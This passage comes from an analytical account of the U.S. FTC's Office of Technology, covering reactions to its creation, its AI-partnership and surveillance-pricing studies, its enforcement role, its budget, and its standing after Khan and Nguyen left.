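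## Reactions, disagreements and the record since

The warmest early reaction came from the White House, which published a statement on launch day by Alexander Macgillivray, the principal deputy U.S. chief technology officer. He called the office "a huge step forward" for the FTC's technical capacity. The White House also linked the office to Biden's wider program on competition and AI, including an executive order he had signed the day before. This praise came from political allies, so it is weak evidence that the office would work.

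Tejas Narechania, faculty director of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology, welcomed the office. He told Popular Science that critics had sometimes accused the FTC of not fully understanding the technology behind the industries it oversees. He thought that with its own experts, the agency could stop relying on "the very entities it's supposed to be scrutinizing" for information. That may be too hopeful, because technologists still depend heavily on what companies hand over, though they can check those records and notice what is missing.

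Lawyers who advise companies expected closer scrutiny. In *FTC Signals Increased Scrutiny of Technology Sector*, the law firm Epstein Becker & Green discussed the launch alongside two years of FTC action on health apps, virtual reality and data collection, and predicted more such action. The firm also thought it unclear how much power the office would have inside the agency. Cozen O'Connor's *New FTC Office of Technology to Provide Technological Expertise* put more emphasis on the FTC's wish to match enforcers abroad.

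The Washington Times (2023) was more combative, reporting that the FTC was planning "aggressive reviews" of the technology sector and that the office was targeting AI and digital advertising companies. Nguyen had mentioned both fields, but mostly as examples of what her team might need to understand.

The same article covered the resignation of Christine Wilson, the last Republican commissioner, who in The Wall Street Journal accused the FTC of "continuing lawlessness." One of her main complaints was that Khan should have stayed out of the agency's internal review of Meta's purchase of Within, a virtual reality company. Before joining the FTC, Khan had argued for blocking any acquisition by Meta. Wilson's complaints were not about technologists, and she voted for the office, so even a harsh critic of Khan apparently saw no reason to oppose it.

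### Technical help or Khan's agenda?

On 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the FTC published results from two 6(b) studies, one on AI partnerships and one on personalized pricing. The two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing the AI partnerships results but opposed publishing the pricing results.

The AI study covered the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The FTC presented the report as the findings of Office of Technology staff and put total investment in the partnerships at more than $20 billion. The partnerships involved more than money, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google also develop their own AI models and rent out the computing power that AI developers need.

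Ferguson explained in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that he voted to publish the staff report on AI partnerships because it added "valuable insights" from company documents to what was already public. He also thought its description of the layers of the AI industry would be useful to others. But he objected to the fifth section, where staff listed possible effects of the partnerships to watch for, because staff had studied only three partnerships, had finished within a year, and had themselves written that the effect on competition was beyond the report's scope. He advised readers to skip that section or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

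Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared that objection but thought the report gave a more detailed picture of the partnerships than anyone had published before. Her approval is notable because she had opposed publishing an earlier 6(b) report on the companies that manage prescription drug benefits. She also suggested investigating whether contracts between cloud companies and AI developers might lead to products that restrict free speech. This was a Republican priority that the same kind of technical and contractual research could serve.

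In an opinion article, *FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute wrote that Khan had investigated whether Big Tech was harming AI competition and "found nothing". He compared her to a reckless prosecutor, but his criticism treats a 6(b) study as if it were a failed prosecution. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs expected the new leadership to use the report's observations about Big Tech, since both Republicans had expressed similar concerns.

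The pricing study caused a sharper dispute. It examined what the FTC called "surveillance pricing", in which sellers use personal data such as location and browsing history to set prices for individual customers. In July 2024, the commissioners had voted unanimously to start the study. Staff drew their first findings from documents supplied by six companies, including Mastercard, Accenture and McKinsey, according to The Record. National Law Review reported that these companies had worked with at least 250 clients, from grocery stores to clothing retailers, and that the commissioners voted 3–2 to release the findings.

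Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that staff had received only a couple of months' worth of company documents and were publishing early impressions and hypothetical examples instead of solid findings. He also worried that companies would cooperate less if the agency released damaging information before they had finished responding. He thanked the staff for their work and blamed the Democratic majority for rushing it out to meet "a nakedly political deadline".

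According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he had said when the study began that consumers might well see personalized pricing as unfair or manipulative, so his objection was not to the subject. Holyoak had complained in July 2024 about loaded vocabulary and preferred neutral terms such as "privacy" or "data practices" to "commercial surveillance".

Ferguson became chair on 20 January 2025, and within days the FTC closed a request for public comments on surveillance pricing that was due to stay open until 17 April, according to Retail Brew's *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers’ surveillance pricing* (2025). But in April 2026 Ferguson told senators that the agency was still working on personalized pricing.

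The Republicans mostly accepted the fact-finding in these studies and objected to the timing, the wording and the predictions. That supports the idea that technical staff can help commissioners who disagree about policy. But the office did not keep entirely to neutral facts, since its staff wrote the section of the AI report that both Republicans considered speculative. Deciding which possible effects of a cloud contract should worry the public involves more judgment than explaining what the contract requires, which is mainly a matter of skill.

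### What the technologists did in enforcement

Enforcement was Nguyen's top priority, so cases should be a better test, but the office's contribution to them is hard to isolate. When she left, Nguyen shared a list of the agency's technology work from June 2021 to January 2025. In her farewell post for the FTC, she credited that work to "staff across the agency", including attorneys, investigators and economists.

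The list begins twenty months before the office existed, so it includes actions that cannot count as the office's achievements. One is the 2021 ban of SpyFone, the maker of an app for secretly tracking people, from the surveillance business. Another is the challenge to Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm, a deal the companies abandoned in February 2022.

Some later cases are better candidates. The FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition after alleging that its system had wrongly flagged innocent customers as shoplifters. It also barred General Motors for five years from giving drivers' location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies. Several companies had to delete algorithms they had trained on improperly obtained data, which requires working out which models used which data. Technologists could help with all of this work, but the FTC did not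 describe what they contributed to each case, and it had used the deletion remedy before the office opened.

The posts on the agency's technology blog are easier to trace to technical staff. In a July 2024 post, staff warned companies against the common claim that hashing makes personal data anonymous. Hashing turns an email address or phone number into a scrambled code, but the same method always produces the same code from the same address, so two companies can compare codes and find out that they share a customer. Another post made a similar point about "data clean rooms", services in which companies combine and analyze their data under set restrictions.

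The FTC also continued to pursue AI cases after Khan left, although the commissioners had not agreed on all of them. In September 2024 it announced Operation AI Comply, a group of cases mostly about deceptive AI claims. Ferguson and Holyoak dissented from the case against Rytr, an AI writing service, and Ferguson wanted to give the industry "the space to realize its full potential". Yet under his leadership the agency settled another case from the group, against Ascend Ecom, which had allegedly promised that its AI tools would help customers earn thousands of dollars a month from online stores.

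In its budget request of April 2026, the FTC listed that settlement among its accomplishments, along with an order against Workado. Workado had advertised its software as 98 percent accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text, but independent testing put the figure at 53 percent. The case resembles Nguyen's example of checking whether an AI product is snake oil. The FTC did not say whether the office had helped, and independent testing could mean that outsiders did the technical work.

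### Was it worth the money?

For fiscal year 2024, Khan asked Congress for $590 million, an increase of $160 million, and 1,690 full-time equivalents, an increase of 310. The FTC assigned 106 of the proposed new posts to the Bureau of Competition and 62 to the Bureau of Consumer Protection.

Although the budget request listed no posts for the Office of Technology, Khan told House appropriators that the FTC needed more resources "so that we can keep pace with an increasingly digitized economy". Her testimony appears in Auto Remarketing's *FTC goes to Congress seeking additional $160M in annual funding*. She said every dollar the FTC spent in fiscal 2022 had returned an estimated $30 in benefits to consumers. She added that it had fewer staff than in 1980, although the economy had since grown sixfold. These were arguments for the whole FTC, and the $30 estimate covered a period before the office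 existed.

On 18 April 2023 Khan and her two remaining colleagues appeared before a different House panel, the one that oversees the FTC. According to *Overreach, Data Privacy & More* (MacLeod and Hobbs, 2023), the hearing was officially about the budget but rarely dealt with it. Republicans accused the agency of exceeding its powers and asked why so many staff were leaving. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the full committee, praised the agency for handling so much with fewer than 1,400 employees. The members seemed ambivalent about paying for about 300 more.

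MacLeod and Hobbs's account includes one exchange that bears on the office, though it does not mention the office itself. Representative Cammack, a Florida Republican, asked about the FTC's use of unpaid consultants and experts. She thought the agency relied on them too much and did not advertise the positions properly. Khan replied that the FTC needed them for technical matters, among other things. Hiring permanent staff through open competition was an obvious alternative to using unpaid experts, though it would cost more.

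Congress did not provide the increase. According to the FTC, its appropriation fell slightly in 2024, stayed flat in 2025 and fell by about 10 percent in 2026:

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Full-time equivalents used |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $430 million | 1,217 |
| 2024 | $425.7 million | 1,292 |
| 2025 | $425.7 million | 1,225 |
| 2026 | $383.6 million | Not yet reported |

The 2024 appropriation was $164.3 million less than Khan had requested. The agency still increased its staff that year, but used about 400 fewer full-time equivalents than she had wanted. In her farewell post, Nguyen compared her colleagues to raccoons who could turn "meager scraps into a banquet".

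A rough estimate suggests that the office used little of the FTC's budget. The agency's 2024 budget request included $70.8 million for pay and benefits for 310 new employees and $21.6 million for their rent, equipment and other costs, or about $298,000 per person. At that rate, a team of twelve would cost about $3.6 million a year, less than 1 percent of the FTC's 2024 appropriation. Technologists may cost more or less than the average new employee, but the office would have been a minor expense even at twice that rate.

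The office's low cost is a reasonable argument for trying it, but there is no good measure of its benefits. In 2025 Amazon settled FTC claims that it had enrolled millions of people in Prime without their consent and made it difficult to cancel. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. If the office's technologists were responsible for even half a percent of that result, the office would have paid for itself for several years. Interface designers should be useful in a case about how web pages steer customers. But the FTC has not published an account of what the technologists did, and the lawyers might have won the same settlement without them.

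### After Khan and Nguyen

Nguyen wrote in her farewell post that the office's work had become "an indelible part of the agency". The FTC's new leadership under Ferguson filled her post with Jake Denton, a former technology policy researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation, who announced his appointment as chief technology officer in February 2025. The Reuters story *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief*, published in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, reported that he had graduated from university in 2021. He had called for Congress to pass AI legislation and for the United States to take a larger part in setting international AI standards.

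Denton's published work was on policy, whereas Nguyen had designed and studied digital products. That difference could have shifted the office toward advising the chair and away from helping with investigations, though a manager does not need to do the technical work personally. His appointment at least preserved the post. Heritage's own Project 2025, widely seen as a blueprint for the Trump administration, had questioned whether the FTC should continue to exist.

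By January 2026 the FTC listed Ian Mason as acting chief technology officer. It is unclear when or why Denton left, or whether the agency has since chosen a permanent successor. The FTC described the office's three jobs much as it had in 2023, and still claimed expertise in fields from software security to machine learning.

Wired reported in 2025 that the FTC had removed at least three Khan-era posts about AI from its website, including some of the office's public work. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* and Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* both relied on that report, so they do not confirm it independently. One of the posts was about AI and the risk of harm to consumers, and another was about open-weights models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Gizmodo described the latter as a case for open AI, while the FTC had described it,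 in a list of its technology work, as covering both benefits and pitfalls.

According to Common Dreams, the administration gave no explanation for removing the posts. The removals suggest that the new leadership did not want the agency to keep promoting some of Khan's views on AI. They do not show that the agency had stopped using technologists in cases, since that work happens mostly out of public view. But public explanations were part of the office's mandate, and the posts also recorded some of what its staff had learned.

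Staff cuts were a more direct threat to a team of about a dozen people, which could lose an entire area of expertise if one person left. In May 2025 Ferguson asked Congress for 1,100 full-time equivalents, 15 percent below the number of staff on the day Trump took office. The FTC did not say how the reduction would affect the Office of Technology. In the same request, it asked for $3.2 million for large-scale data storage and computing. It argued that its cases would "increasingly turn on" its ability to handle complex data, which was growing by about 15 percent a year. This resembles the argument for the office, but the money was for equipment and cloud services.

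By April 2026 the Commission had only two members, Ferguson and Mark Meador, but its budget request that month still listed the office among those supporting the three bureaus. The FTC did not describe the office's output, and the only 6(b) study it named as ongoing was about prescription drug benefits. It also did not count the office's posts separately, but they are probably among the 294 it grouped under "support".

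Other signs suggest the office had become less prominent. In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, the FTC (2026) named the three bureaus and the Office of Policy Planning as the four components that carry out its work, omitting the Office of Technology. The omission is weak evidence, since the testimony only briefly introduced the agency, but Policy Planning has the same formal status and was included.

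In June 2026, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the FTC needed a larger budget because lawsuits were expensive and it had to hire antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals.
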